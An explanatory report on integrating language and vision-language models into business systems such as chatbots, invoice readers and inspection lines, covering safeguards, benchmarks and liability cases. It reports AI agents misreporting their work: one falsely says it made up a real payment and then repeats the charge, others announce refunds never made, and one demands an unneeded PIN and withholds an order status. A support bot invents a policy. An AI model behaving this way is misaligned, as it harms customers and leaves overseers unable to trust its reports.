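# Adding foundation models to existing operational systems: conversational interfaces, document understanding and multimodal quality control

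## The older systems and what a foundation model changes in them

A foundation model is a large model that a developer trains on broad data and others adapt to many tasks. Two kinds matter most in business software: large language models (LLMs), which read and write text, and vision-language models (VLMs), which take images as well as text and produce text. Companies now add both to operational systems, the software that does an organisation's daily work, such as order handling, invoice payment or product inspection. Most of these systems are older than the models. They already contained narrow pattern recognition, and their builders put checks around it that stop many bad entries from reaching the system of record, the database whose entries the organisation treats as authoritative. Engineers designed those checks for the errors of clerks and narrow software, and foundation models make somewhat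 different errors.

### Three narrow systems

An older customer-service chatbot runs on an intent classifier, which assigns each message one label from a fixed list. The label triggers a script or a database query. In *When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?*, Rodrigues and Vas (2026) give the example of "what's my balance?", which maps to the label for an account balance (NLU is natural-language understanding). The classifier also returns a confidence score. *Spyre-Accelerated Retrieval-Augmented Generation on IBM LinuxONE* (2026) describes a design for IBM servers in which a message that scores above 0.85 moves on with its label, and a message that scores below goes to a clarification step, which can ask the customer to rephrase. Operations staff can change the threshold. The classifier can still mislabel a message, so someone who wants to stop a delivery may get the script for changing an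 address, but nobody will get a reply that is not in the scripts.

Invoice readers grew out of optical character recognition (OCR). *OCR in the Foundation Model Era* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) recounts that by the 1950s, dedicated devices matched the shapes on a page against stored character templates. Invoice software added templates for the layout of the whole page. *CloudScan* (Palm, Winther and Laws, 2017) describes the usual sequence. Someone marks the relevant fields on a sample invoice, and the software stores the keywords and positions that go with each field. When a new invoice arrives, the software works out which template it fits, often from the sender's address. It then uses the stored keywords and positions to find candidates for each field, scores them by measures such as their distance from the keyword, and keeps the best. CloudScan itself replaced the templates with a single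 trained model, followed by a typical filter. After the model classifies the text, a parser rejects any candidate that does not suit the field, so the words "Foo Bar" can never become the invoice total. Any value these systems output is text they found on the page, though they may misread a character.

On a production line, the equivalent is automatic optical inspection. *A Survey of Detection Methods for Die Attachment and Wire Bonding Defects* (2022) divides such a system into a camera with its own lighting, a program that analyses the picture, and an output device that receives a list of defects and sorts the parts. The analysis may be simple. *VizInspect Pro* (2022) checks for cable connectors by aligning each photograph with a picture of a correct unit, the "golden template", and comparing the relevant region with stored examples. It converts the similarities into a probability and applies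 a default cut-off of 50 per cent, which users can change to get fewer errors of one type but more of the other.

More recent inspection systems learn what a good part looks like. Ferrari, Zanarini and colleagues (2026), in *Integration of deep generative Anomaly Detection algorithm in high-speed industrial line*, built one for strips of plastic medicine vials. They trained a neural network to compress and reconstruct pictures, using only pictures of good vials. The network reconstructs unfamiliar regions badly, so the anomaly score is one minus the structural similarity between the photograph and its reconstruction. The machine rejects the product if any patch of the picture scores above the threshold.

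Each of these designs has a closed set of possible outputs: a label on the list, a string from the page, or accept or reject. Each output comes with a number on which staff can set a threshold. The task is also narrow enough for someone to have measured the error rate. Deng (2026), in *Distribution-free false-alarm calibration and chance-corrected spatial evaluation for industrial anomaly detection*, says that an inspection system needs a threshold, an estimate of how often good parts trigger an alarm at that threshold, and the share of defects it catches there. An overall accuracy score can't replace these figures, because a detector can generally rank defective parts above good ones and still miss many defects at the threshold in use. Ferrari and colleagues tuned their threshold on one set of good and defective samples and used a separate test kit to measure the errors. A plant manager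 with such figures knows roughly what to expect, as long as the vials, lamps and camera don't change.

### The safeguards around them

Few firms let even a well-measured classifier write directly to their accounts. A requested change must first pass transaction validation, a set of automatic tests that run before the software writes the change to the system of record. These tests check, for example, that the user has permission, that no required field is empty and that the amount is within the limit. GAO's *Federal Internal Control Standards*, which the audit office of the US Congress issues for federal agencies, includes among its examples rules that detect erroneous values before processing. Another common test rejects duplicates. The Treasury Office of Inspector General's *Fiscal Service's Sensitive Payment Systems' Controls are Generally Adequate* (2026), an audit of US government payment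 systems, describes an international system that lacked this test. Certain agencies could enter the same schedule number twice, and duplicate payments went out.

A rule check tests content against a stated rule. For example, rule *BR-CO-15* in Peppol, a network for electronic invoices, requires the total with VAT to equal the total without VAT plus the VAT, and a breach is flagged as "fatal". An invoice with a net amount of 1,000, VAT of 200 and a total of 1,020 fails, whether a clerk, a scanner or a language model swapped the digits.

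At an approval gate, a person must confirm an action before it takes effect. In the US Treasury's Secure Payment System, a data entry operator creates a payment schedule, and a certifying officer examines and approves it. The Bureau of the Fiscal Service, which disburses the money, does not let one person hold both roles. Auditors call this segregation of duties. According to GAO, errors, misuse and fraud are more likely when one person controls all the key aspects of a transaction. A single approval can still cover many payments, though, because it applies to the whole schedule.

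These safeguards act before the event, so they are what GAO calls preventive controls. Detective controls, such as a review after payment, find errors that have already happened. GAO advises managers to consider preventive controls first.

### Why firms add foundation models

The older systems' narrow scope kept errors within bounds but also made the systems laborious to extend. Palm and colleagues note that each supplier typically has its own invoice layout. A template system cannot read an unfamiliar layout accurately, so a new supplier requires a new template. *Developing an OCR model for Extracting Information from Invoices with Korean Language* (2026) also notes that writing separate rules for every document structure takes time and depends heavily on how well the rule writer understands the documents. According to Microsoft's documentation for its Document Intelligence service, customers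 need a separate template model for each variation in layout, while a single neural model, which starts from a base model trained on a large collection of documents, covers all of them.

Classifiers have a similar problem with language. A firm that wants its chatbot to handle a new kind of request must collect examples, label them and retrain the classifier. Rodrigues and Vas draw on their experience with a voice platform where each client application has its own list of actions, usually with little or no labelled data. A classifier trained on one application's list cannot return labels from another's. An LLM can receive the new list as part of its instructions, with no training for the task, and customers can phrase their requests as they please.

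Ferrari and colleagues point out that hand-tuned vision programs for inspection usually suit one product and one camera arrangement, and often cannot tell a moving bubble from a foreign particle. Suppliers of foundation models promise to reduce this kind of manual setup. Microsoft, for instance, says on the sales page for its document analysers that customers can describe the fields they want in plain language, without labelling anything.

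### What the model brings with it

An LLM writes its output one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, given its instructions, the input and the text it has already produced. *The Price of Intelligence*, by Russinovich, Salem and colleagues, explains that applications seldom just take the most probable token. They sample, which means they pick a token at random, favouring the more probable ones. The same message can therefore get different answers.

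This procedure does not confine the output to a list. A developer can write the permitted labels into the instructions and add a schema, a formal description of the fields and data types a record must have, along with software that rejects any output that does not match it. These measures largely restore the closed set for labels, but they constrain a supplier's name or a reply to a customer much less, because almost any string of letters fits a text field.

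Much of the system's behaviour now depends on the prompt, the text that the model receives with each request. Vinay writes in *Failure Modes in LLM Systems* (2025) that changing the wording, format or order of a prompt can markedly alter the output even when the meaning stays the same. Russinovich and colleagues give a hypothetical case in which a model recalls a fact for 99 per cent of the plausible ways of asking and fails on the rest. The firm writes only part of the prompt, which also includes text from outside, such as a customer's message or a supplier's invoice.

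Developers train foundation models on enormous, general collections of text, and VLMs on images too, without any particular firm's invoices or vials in mind. A new model therefore has no known error rate for a firm's own task. The firm can measure one, but it needs labelled examples from its own work to do so, and these are part of what it had hoped to do without.

Many firms also rent the model from an outside supplier, who decides when to change or withdraw it. In Microsoft's service, even a model that a customer has trained on its own documents stops working when Microsoft retires the version of the interface behind it. GAO expects an agency to authorise, document, test and independently review every change to its software, but a supplier's update can reach users before the agency has done any of this. GAO touches on this problem in its standards, where it asks managers to evaluate the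 risks that AI software poses to the completeness, accuracy and validity of the information they exchange with it.

### Beside the old component, in front of it, or in its stead

How much of this reaches the business depends on where the firm puts the model.

A foundation model placed beside the old component takes over part of the work. Rodrigues and Vas describe a fast classifier that handles ordinary messages, with an LLM as a fallback when confidence is low. *Spyre-Accelerated Retrieval-Augmented Generation on IBM LinuxONE* describes a classifier intended partly to save money. A request for an account balance should go to the transaction system, and only questions that need a written answer should reach the LLM. *Not All Fallbacks Are Failures* (2026), a paper on voice assistants, describes a more restricted arrangement. An older classifier shortlists five intents and the LLM picks one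 of them or a fallback label, which keeps the output about as limited as it was before the LLM was added.

A model in front of the old component prepares its input. An LLM might condense a rambling complaint into one sentence for the classifier, or a VLM might turn a photographed delivery note into typed fields for the existing matching software. The old list and threshold still apply, but only to the model's version, because the old component never receives the original. If the LLM drops a "not" from the complaint, the classifier receives a well-formed sentence and may well give it a high score, so the old confidence score is less reliable here than it seems.

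The most thorough change is to replace the old component with the model. *Do Large Language Models Need Intent?* (2025) discusses customer service systems in which one LLM interprets the message and writes the reply in one process, though it adds that explicit intent labels remain useful in some situations. Removing the classifier also removes the closed list and the measured threshold. Unless someone rebuilds them, the firm has to rely on later safeguards. Replacement is far from universal, and Li and colleagues find specialist, hybrid and unified systems all in use for reading documents.

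### Hallucination, drift, sycophancy and the errors they produce

Hallucination is output that a model presents as fact without support from the input, the records or the world. When an invoice has no purchase-order number, for example, the model might fill the field with a plausible one. Russinovich and colleagues also count omissions, such as a treatment summary that leaves out one of the drugs. For document reading, Li and colleagues set a strict standard that requires visual evidence in the image for every element of the output. The invented purchase-order number fails that standard even if it happens to be correct.

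Drift is a change over time in the inputs, the model or its outputs that makes earlier tests a poor guide to present behaviour. It can occur in any camera system, where a new lamp above the conveyor can shift the scores. With foundation models, drift can also come from the supplier changing the model. Vinay notes that a new version can introduce faults into behaviour that had been stable. After such an update, an invoice reader might start to interpret 03/04 as 4 March instead of 3 April.

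Sycophancy is a model's tendency to go along with what a person says or wants when the evidence does not support it. For example, a customer insists that an employee promised a refund, and the chatbot apologises and agrees to pay even though the order history contains no such promise. The older systems had no real equivalent. A document template, for instance, applies the same rules whatever a supplier says.

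Any of these can lead to a rule-breaking error, which violates a format, permission or business rule that the software tests. The old checks will stop the mismatched VAT total, for example, whatever its cause. They can also lead to a valid-but-wrong error, which satisfies all of those rules but is still false or unintended. For example, 4 March is a real date in the right format, so the firm pays the invoice a month early. Similarly, the refund is for a genuine order and falls below the limit. A lookup will reject the invented purchase-order number if no such order exists, but will accept it if it happens to match another open order from the same supplier.

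"Valid" in this phrase means only that the entry passes the tests. GAO uses the word more strictly, to mean that a recorded transaction actually occurred and relates to the organisation. Vinay describes a closely related class of failure, in which output is "syntactically valid but semantically incompatible" with the surrounding application and triggers no alert.

Older systems also made errors that looked valid. A classifier could choose the wrong script, and a scanner could read a 3 as an 8 in an invoice number that no rule covered. But firms could measure how often this happened, and a low confidence score sent some of the doubtful cases to a person. A language model is designed to produce likely text, which tends to have the right format, so its mistakes more often look like correct entries. The proportion that gets through depends on which fields a firm's rules cover. Once an error passes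 every automatic test, the approval gate is the only old preventive safeguard left, and the approver is unlikely to notice the error without checking the customer's message or the original invoice.

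## Conversational interfaces that read and change business records

A chatbot built on a language model can change a firm's records as well as follow scripts and query databases. It does this through tool calls, which are structured requests that the model writes and other software carries out. Developers call this combination of model and tools an agent. Suppose a customer writes to a furniture shop, "Move my delivery and refund the fee." The message doesn't include the order number, the new date or the amount, so the agent has to find or ask for all three before it changes anything.

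### Reading the request and finding the facts

The agent first interprets the message. "The fee" might be the original delivery charge or a surcharge for changing the date, and the customer may be demanding a refund or only asking whether one is possible. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, 2026) describes a test agent, built at Salesforce, that uses a router for this step. The model reads the message and the conversation so far, then picks either one group of tools, such as those for transfers, or a label that triggers a fixed refusal. The agent can use only that group's tools until the customer writes again. This limits the damage from a misreading but works less well when a message contains two requests. If rescheduling and refunds are in different groups, the agent can move the delivery without handling the refund.

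To give the agent the facts it needs, software then searches the firm's help pages for passages about delivery fees and adds them to the prompt, and a tool call fetches the customer's orders. The search may return last year's policy, or a passage about parcels when the customer bought a sofa. If it returns nothing useful, the model may invent a plausible rule. The records can also mislead the agent if the customer has two open orders, or if the sales system and the warehouse hold different delivery dates.

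In *Era by Eon* (2026), Gruenbaum, Porat and colleagues measured how agents cope with records that disagree, using a benchmark developed by their employer, Eon. The benchmark generates a fictional company with 250 customers and simulates its business applications, which the agents can read but not change. In one question, two sales databases hold different amounts for the same deal, and the agent must report the amount in the company's forecast. A property on one of the records names the other database as the system of record. Twelve agents, each pairing one of six models with one of two agent programs, tried the question three times each. Seven of the 36 runs gave the right answer, six of them by Claude Fable 5.1.

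The two hardest questions had no such label. In one, a customer had signed one of several renewal offers, and the agent could identify it only by checking which offer's price was still valid on the day of signing. In the other, there was an abandoned project list alongside the live one. Agents answered these questions correctly in only 1 of 72 runs. The four strongest agents made fewer tool calls here than on any of the other six questions, and they never declined to answer. Gruenbaum and colleagues say this pattern fits an agent that reads the record named in the question, finds a plausible value and stops.

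Another of their questions resembles the case of the customer with the fee. A contract record shows a service credit of 0 per cent, but on a recorded call a salesperson had promised five points for every month with an urgent support ticket, up to a maximum of fifteen. The right answer was 15 per cent, so an agent that relied on the contract field would refuse the customer a credit that the firm owed. The agents reached a fully correct answer in 10 of 36 runs.

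The four strongest models correctly answered 22 to 25 of 27 questions with written rules when they could run code, so weak arithmetic does not explain these failures. But the harder set has only eight questions about one generated company, and its designers made the obvious answer wrong every time. It is therefore better evidence of how agents handle misleading records than of how often a real firm's records would mislead them.

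### Choosing the tool and making the change

The agent next chooses a tool, perhaps one that reschedules a delivery. Calls to nonexistent tools are easy to stop because the software has no function to run. They also seem to be rare, as Banerjee and colleagues counted 27 in 8,880 runs. Calling a real tool at the wrong moment is harder to catch. For example, some of the payment tasks in their study only require reading an account balance, but the tool that reads the balance is in the same group as the one that takes a payment.

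The model must also supply the tool's arguments, which are the values the tool needs to run. The refund needs an order and an amount, and the delivery needs an order and a date. A schema can require a valid date, but it can't ensure that the model correctly interprets "Friday" as this week or next. If two customers share a surname, the agent may pick the wrong one, and the change will go through if the agent has access to both accounts. A firm can remove some of this risk by taking the customer number from the login instead of from the model.

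When the call reaches the firm's own software, the software validates the transaction and either makes the change or returns a rejection. In one of Banerjee and colleagues' runs, a simulated customer asked to transfer $1,000 from an account that held $180. The agent called a tool that tests a transfer before making it, got back "Insufficient funds", and told the customer. The customer had meant $50, so the agent tested that amount and made the transfer. The existing safeguard worked as intended, and the model responded well to the rejection. Getting no response is worse, because if the connection drops just after a refund goes through, an agent that tries again may pay it twice.

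### The reply, which no transaction test reads

Finally, the model tells the customer what has happened. By then it may have made an error of action, meaning a wrong or missing change to the records, such as a change to the wrong customer's order, a duplicate transaction or a skipped step. In its reply it can also make an error of speech, meaning a false statement to the customer, such as an invented policy or "I've refunded your fee" when no refund has taken place.

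Transaction validation runs only when software tries to write to the system of record, so it cannot catch false statements in the model's replies to customers. If the model announces a refund without calling the refund tool, the validator has no refund to check. The accounts stay correct, but the customer waits for money that will not arrive. Validation also cannot catch a step that the agent left out, because an omitted step produces no write request.

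A false statement by the model can also lead to a wrong action. The model might invent a rule that customers who reschedule get their fee back, and then issue the refund. That refund is a valid-but-wrong error, because the validator can check the amount but not the reason.

Sometimes an agent retrieves the right information but fails to report it. Banerjee and colleagues describe an earlier run, outside their main comparison, in which Grok 4.6 only had to look up the status of an order. The agent asked for a PIN it did not need, and the simulated customer made one up. The agent submitted this PIN 18 times, and it was rejected each time. Along the way, the agent looked up the order and got the status "Delivered", but instead of reporting it, the agent kept asking for the PIN until time ran out.

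### Success rates on business tasks

CRM-Agent-Bench is named after customer relationship management, the software in which firms keep their customer records. It has 555 tasks in nine areas of business, from retail to payments. Each run starts with a fresh set of synthetic records, and another model plays the customer and receives the agent's replies but not its tool calls. Software then checks the log of tool calls and the final records against the task's requirements. These can cover which tools the agent had to call, with which arguments and in what order, what the final records should contain, and what the agent had to leave alone. If there are requirements for the reply, a further model judges the conversation. A run counts as a strict success only if it meets every requirement.

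Strict success rates across the sixteen systems ranged from 64.32 per cent, for GPT-4.1 Nano and Nemotron 3.5 Lightning 30B, to 83.60 per cent for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The top eight were within three points of each other, too close to rank on one run per task. The differences between areas were larger. Customer support, where the delivery request would belong, was the hardest, averaging 56.35 per cent, followed by travel at 77.15 per cent. All sixteen systems did worse on customer support than they did overall. Muse Glimmer 30B had the highest customer support score, 68 per cent, but came twelfth overall, so a firm that chooses by overall score may not get the best model for its help desk.

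Banerjee and colleagues also compared what the agents told customers with what they had done. On the 402 tasks with requirements for the reply, the agents produced an acceptable reply in 5,592 runs, but 650 of these runs (about one in nine) failed some other requirement. A supervisor who read only the conversations would have counted all 650 as successes. In 508 of them the agent left out a required operation or did not repeat it often enough, and in 399 it supplied wrong arguments; many runs had both faults. Only 95 involved a forbidden call or argument.

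The same imbalance appears in the 165 tasks with explicit prohibitions, where the agents respected every prohibition in 91.2 per cent of runs but completed the whole task in only 66.8 per cent. Most of a firm's existing safeguards are also prohibitions, so on this evidence they guard against a less common failure than leaving part of the work undone.

Requiring repeated success lowers the figures further. Over three rounds, Gemini 3.8 Flash averaged 85.53 per cent, but it passed only 78.20 per cent of the tasks all three times. If every task had the same independent chance of success, that figure would have been about 63 per cent, so many of the failures must recur on the same tasks. Other failures are intermittent. The second and third rounds each had 480 passes, but 30 tasks changed outcome between them. Once a firm has found the tasks that fail repeatedly, it can give them to staff. Intermittent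 failures are harder to plan for, because a task may pass every trial before launch and fail afterwards.

These rates come from simulated customers and invented records, and they may overstate the agents' performance. Only 200 of the 555 tasks check the contents of the records at the end, and each check covers only the fields on its list, so it misses damage elsewhere. The rates could also understate performance, because a list of required tool calls could fail an agent that reached the right result another way.

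### A checkout that ran twice

One run of Claude Sonnet 4.6 contains both kinds of error. The customer wanted to pay $15.50 through PayPal. The agent had to take the payment, send a receipt, award loyalty points and log the transaction, in that order. It did all four on its first turn and correctly told the customer the purchase had earned 155 points.

The customer then pressed for timestamps and more reference numbers, which the tools had not returned. The agent responded that it had made up its earlier result. This was false, because the payment was real and appeared in the log. On a later turn, the agent ran the whole sequence again. The second payment received its own transaction number and earned another 155 points, bringing the customer's loyalty balance to 310.

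The run passed the checks on actions, arguments and order because the agent had made every required call correctly and its extra calls broke no rule on the list. The judge model also accepted the conversation. It found the correct statement about 155 points and reported no contradiction, although in between the agent had denied making a payment that it had made. Only the check on the final records failed, because the balance was not the required 155.

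A firm's own validation might have let both payments through, because each was complete and they had different transaction numbers. A test for payments with the same account, amount and day would have stopped the second one, but it would also stop a customer who wanted to buy the same thing twice. The benchmark detected the double charge only indirectly, through a condition on loyalty points that this task happened to include, and would otherwise have counted the run as a success.

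### Why models answer when they do not know

When a model invents a policy, the reason is often that its search found no relevant passage, on delivery fees for example, and it guessed instead of saying so. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, from Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares models, measures this tendency with factual questions from business, law, health and other fields. Of the questions that a model fails to answer correctly, the hallucination rate is the share that it answers wrongly, rather than partially or not at all. A rate of 50 per cent means that the model gave a wrong answer to half of those questions, not that half of all its answers were wrong.

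When current models fail to answer a question correctly, they differ widely in how often they give a wrong answer rather than declining to answer. Two of Google's models, Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon, have the lowest rate of wrong answers in such cases, 4 per cent. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that, on the previous version of the test, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a rate of 51 per cent at its highest effort setting, down from 92 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude Fable 5.2 answers the most questions correctly, 79 per cent. Its net score, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones, is 67, so about 12 of the remaining 21 answers per 100 questions are wrong, a rate of roughly 57 per cent. A low rate evidently doesn't depend on broad knowledge, since LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has a rate of only 8 per cent.

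Scoring helps explain why a capable model would guess. Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else. A guess with a 20 per cent chance of being right earns 0.2 points on average, and "I don't know" earns zero, so guessing never lowers the expected score. If a wrong answer loses a point, the same guess loses 0.6 points on average, and answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above one half. Gruenbaum and colleagues, for example, count a refusal to answer as a failure because all their questions have answers. That is reasonable in a test of skill, but a developer who tuned a model to do well on it would have no reason to teach the model to decline to answer when it is unsure.

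The same arithmetic applies in training. If a developer rewards a model for correct answers but not for answering "I don't know", the model will tend to always give an answer. That may not suit the firm that uses it. If a wrong statement about refunds does nine times as much harm as a right one does good, and passing the customer to a colleague does neither good nor harm, the model should answer only when it is more than 90 per cent likely to be right.

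AA-Omniscience tests what models can recall, but a support agent normally has the firm's policy in its prompt. The agent's error rate should therefore be much lower than these figures, at least when the search finds the right page.

### A field trial run by the seller

Evidence from live websites is valuable even when it comes from an interested party, because simulated customers don't spend money. *Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026) describes a randomised trial of a sales agent called Javo on 100 commercial websites between May and September 2026. Tannenbaum, the sole author, is the founder and chief executive of the company that runs Javo. He states that he claims no independent statistical review or registration of the study, and that many of the sites came through his own client and agency network.

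The trial randomly assigned 14.8 million visitors to a site without an agent, to Javo, or to an otherwise identical agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Twenty sites also had a group with human chat staff. Both agents could search the catalogue, fill a basket or start a booking, and hand the visitor to a person. Revenue per visitor was 10.0 per cent higher with Javo than with no agent (95 per cent confidence interval 5.1 to 14.9).

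The trial also examined errors in what the agents told visitors. Both agents worked behind an output filter that compared any prices, discounts and policy statements in a reply with the site's own data before the visitor saw it, much as transaction validation checks changes to records. Auditors who did not know which agent they were reading then examined 2,000 conversations from each, along with any that monitoring software or a complaint had flagged. They found unsupported claims in 0.15 per cent of Javo's turns and 0.56 per cent of GPT-5.2's, and three unauthorised offers from GPT-5.2 but none from Javo.

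Those percentages are small, but they apply to single turns. The median conversation with GPT-5.2 had six messages. If the agent wrote half of them, about one conversation in sixty contained an unsupported claim. With 459,500 visitors talking to that agent, that would be several thousand conversations in five months, even with a filter in place. Such a filter can stop a wrong price because the site has the right one on file, but there is much less to check against when an agent tells a visitor that a sofa is durable enough for a family with three children.

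Tannenbaum also tested a version of Javo without the training examples that teach it limits, such as not offering discounts outside the site's policy. This version did slightly better on a sales benchmark, scoring 7.13 out of 10 against the full version's 7.01. But on a separate test of serving retail customers within a shop's policy, it succeeded 58 per cent of the time, against 73 per cent for the full version. Training a model to sell can therefore make it worse at following rules unless the developer trains it for both.

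Besides the conflict of interest, there are two other reasons to treat the results with some caution. The plan for the comparison with human staff allowed Javo to fall short by up to 10 per cent, but the reported results use a margin of 7 per cent. Javo meets both margins, so the discrepancy does not change the outcome, but registering the plan in advance would have settled which one applied. Tannenbaum also settled on GPT-5.2 in April 2026, and newer models may do better.

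### Who answers for a false statement

A chatbot's false answer can cost a firm money even if the chatbot changes no records. In April 2025, users of Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, found that logging in on one machine ended their session on another. When one of them wrote to customer support, an AI system called "Sam" replied that a new policy allowed only one device per subscription. Cursor had no such policy. The story spread on Reddit and Hacker News, and several users said they had cancelled their subscriptions. Michael Truell, a co-founder, then wrote on Reddit that customers were free to use several machines and that the support bot had been wrong.

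A customer who has acted on such a statement may want the firm to honour it, as in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. In November 2022, after a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply "within 90 days of the date your ticket was issued", but linked to a page where the airline stated that the discount did not apply after completed travel. Moffatt bought two flights for a total of C$1,630.36 and applied for the discount within a week. The airline refused, though one of its representatives later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

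Air Canada's refund process worked. Staff checked the claim against the real policy and rejected it, as a rule check would have done. But Moffatt had already paid full fare, relying on the chatbot's reply.

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, called this "a remarkable submission". He held that the airline is responsible for all the information on its website, whether from a static page or a chatbot, and that it had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. He also saw no reason customers should have to check one part of a website against another. The Civil Resolution Tribunal awarded Moffatt $650.88 in damages, or $812.02 with interest and fees.

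PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026), a trade-press article on chatbot liability, dates firms' legal exposure from the Air Canada decision and describes the 90-day policy as a fabrication. Both claims go further than the decision does. Air Canada never disclosed how its chatbot worked, and *A Word of Caution*, a commentary by the law firm McMillan, notes that it is unclear whether the chatbot used AI at all. An outdated script could have produced the same sentence. Business Law Today also points out that the decision did not come from a court, so judges are free to reason differently.

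Another firm might defend itself better than Air Canada did. Moffatt's claim was for negligent misrepresentation, which requires a lack of reasonable care, so records of how a firm tested and corrected its chatbot could matter. Air Canada also relied on terms in its tariff, but that defence failed because it did not produce the relevant part. A link to the correct policy did not help Air Canada either.

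## Document understanding: from character recognition to vision-language models

Software that reads invoices, claim forms or delivery notes starts from an image, whereas a chatbot receives the customer's words as typed. Every later step in the process depends on how the software reads that image. If it reads an invoice total of 1,280 as 1,260, the payment system receives only the incorrect figure.

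### Two routes from a page to a record

Older document-understanding systems work in three stages. In character recognition, software straightens the scan, finds the lines of text and identifies the characters in each, producing strings with coordinates and confidence scores. Layout analysis then groups the strings into blocks, such as an address or a table, and puts them in reading order. Finally, field rules, such as a template's keywords and positions, are used to extract the values. Li and colleagues note that engineers can test and upgrade these components separately, but that errors in one carry over to the next. For example, if layout analysis mistakes the bottom row of a table for a footer, the item in that row will not be extracted.

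A VLM can do all of this in one process. An image encoder divides the page into patches and converts them into lists of numbers called visual tokens. A small network, the projector, translates these into the form that the language model uses for words. The firm's instructions name the fields to extract, usually with a schema. The language model uses the translated tokens and the instructions to write a finished record with a supplier, a date and a total. Because the model receives the page and the instructions together, it can treat text in the document as an instruction.

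Many systems combine the two approaches. In some, a layout detector divides the page into regions and a VLM reads each one. In others, character recognition still produces the text, and a language model replaces only the rules for extracting fields.

### What a firm gains

A VLM needs no template and can use the meaning of the surrounding words to find a value in an unfamiliar layout. *Beyond Accuracy* (Patel, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) measured the benefit on 750 synthetic cheques. Each system had to extract the payee, amount, date and bank. The main score, F1, runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of returned values that are correct with the share of true values that the system found. Character recognition with manually written patterns scored 0.395 and got no cheque completely right. GPT-5, with no training on these cheques, scored 0.928. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model that the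 team trained on 2,998 similar cheques, scored 0.985.

Patel and colleagues intended the manually written patterns as a minimum baseline, so a carefully built template system would presumably do better. They also gave GPT-4.1 the character recognition output, and it scored 0.917, slightly higher than the 0.909 it scored when given the images directly. Most of the gain on these cheques therefore came from replacing the field rules with a language model, and replacing character recognition as well added nothing.

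Reading the image directly helps more when the image is poor. Li and colleagues report results on 1,355 pages recaptured under five conditions, such as warping and changed lighting. PP-StructureV3, a toolkit of separate components, scored 84.68 out of 100 on flat scans but only 37.98 on skewed pages. All the generative systems in the comparison stayed above 85 in every condition.

A system with a high F1 can still get many records wrong. The five commercial systems in the cheque study always returned well-formed output, but they got all four fields right on only 14.8 to 45.4 per cent of cheques. Dates caused most of the errors, because the models tended to return every string on the cheque that looked like a date. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, returned 304 correct dates and 686 false ones. These are 2025 models, and newer ones may do better, but the trained open model got 88.9 per cent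 of cheques completely right.

### What it gives up

With the older character-recognition route, each value has a position on the page, so a reviewer can click on the total and see where it came from. An invented purchase-order number would be easy to spot because it would not appear at its recorded position. Plain text output from a VLM generally doesn't include positions. Some VLMs also output coordinates, but these can be made up along with the value, and Li and colleagues find that general-purpose models are still weak at locating text.

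The firm also loses the recogniser's confidence score for each character. A VLM computes a probability for each token, but Yao, Kulshrestha and colleagues (2025) cite evidence in *Reading Between the Lines* that these probabilities are often a poor guide to whether the text is correct.

A model flexible enough to find a number in any layout can also put it in the wrong field. On one receipt in *UNIKIE-BENCH* (2026), a strong model confused quantities with unit prices.

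### A copier that changed digits

Machines were producing plausible but wrong digits before VLMs existed. In July 2013 the German computer scientist David Kriesel noticed that a Xerox machine had altered the room sizes on a construction plan. As he recounts in *Xerox scanners/photocopiers randomly alter numbers in scanned documents*, the copy labelled one room as about 22 square metres and a much larger room next to it as 14. The false digits were crisp and neatly placed. Character recognition was switched off, so it could not have caused the errors. In a table of costs, a 65 had become an 85, which was noticed because the figures in such tables normally rise from row to row.

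The cause was the compression method. The software cut each page into small images, grouped those that looked alike, and stored one image from each group to use in place of the rest. If it put a 6 in a group of 8s, the scan showed a perfect 8. A lossless version of the method also stores the differences between each original image and its replacement, but Xerox's software apparently left out that step. Xerox at first told customers to use a higher quality setting. It then confirmed an eight-year-old bug that could occur at every setting, and in August it began to release patches for hundreds of thousands of machines. In 2015 Germany's Federal Office for Information Security banned the image format, JBIG2, for archiving.

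The copier confused digits by shape alone, so its errors could be absurd, like the room sizes. A VLM also uses meaning, so its substitutions fit their surroundings better. But it leaves the source image intact, so its output can be checked, whereas a firm that had scanned its files on a faulty Xerox and thrown away the paper had nothing to compare the scans with.

### Why a VLM writes what is likely

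The language model inside a VLM has learned from text which words and figures tend to occur together. Researchers call this its language prior, and it often helps. Suppose a smudged digit looks three times as likely to be a 6 as an 8, while the rest of the line makes an 8 ten times as likely as a 6. Combining the two gives odds of 10 to 3 for the 8, or about 77 per cent. On clean print, the image might favour the 6 by 1,000 to 1, so the model should read a 6 despite the context.

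A VLM doesn't keep two separate sets of odds, but the example helps to distinguish two faults. If the digit is a blot and the model writes a likely digit, it is guessing when it should report that the digit is unreadable. A better scan would help with this fault. If the digit is clear and the model writes a likelier one instead, it is overriding legible text, and a better scan wouldn't help.

A firm's own training examples can also create a prior. Patel and colleagues trained a smaller model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, on cheques that were all dated in 2024, and it reached an F1 of 0.983 on similar cheques. When they tested it on 400 cheques of an Indian design, it returned the date 06/05/2024 for every one.

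### Filling a gap

*Seeing is Believing?* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test of gap-filling called KIE-HVQA. It has 400 images, including receipts, invoices and identity cards, with some of the characters blurred or covered. A model should copy the characters that are clear or that a person could still make out, and leave a space for the rest. If the word is "Beautiful" and a blot covers the "ti", the right answer has a space in place of the "ti". To score each answer, the edit distance (the number of single-character changes needed to reach the right answer) is divided by the length of the longer string, and the result is subtracted from one.

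GPT-4o averaged 30.21 out of 100 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 35.03, while a seven-billion-parameter model that He and colleagues trained for the task scored 58.05. The low scores probably exaggerate how much the commercial models invented. GPT-4o scored lower on perfectly legible characters (22.78) than on unclear ones (36.13), yet it nearly matched the trained model on a standard extraction test. It may have handled the unusual answer format badly.

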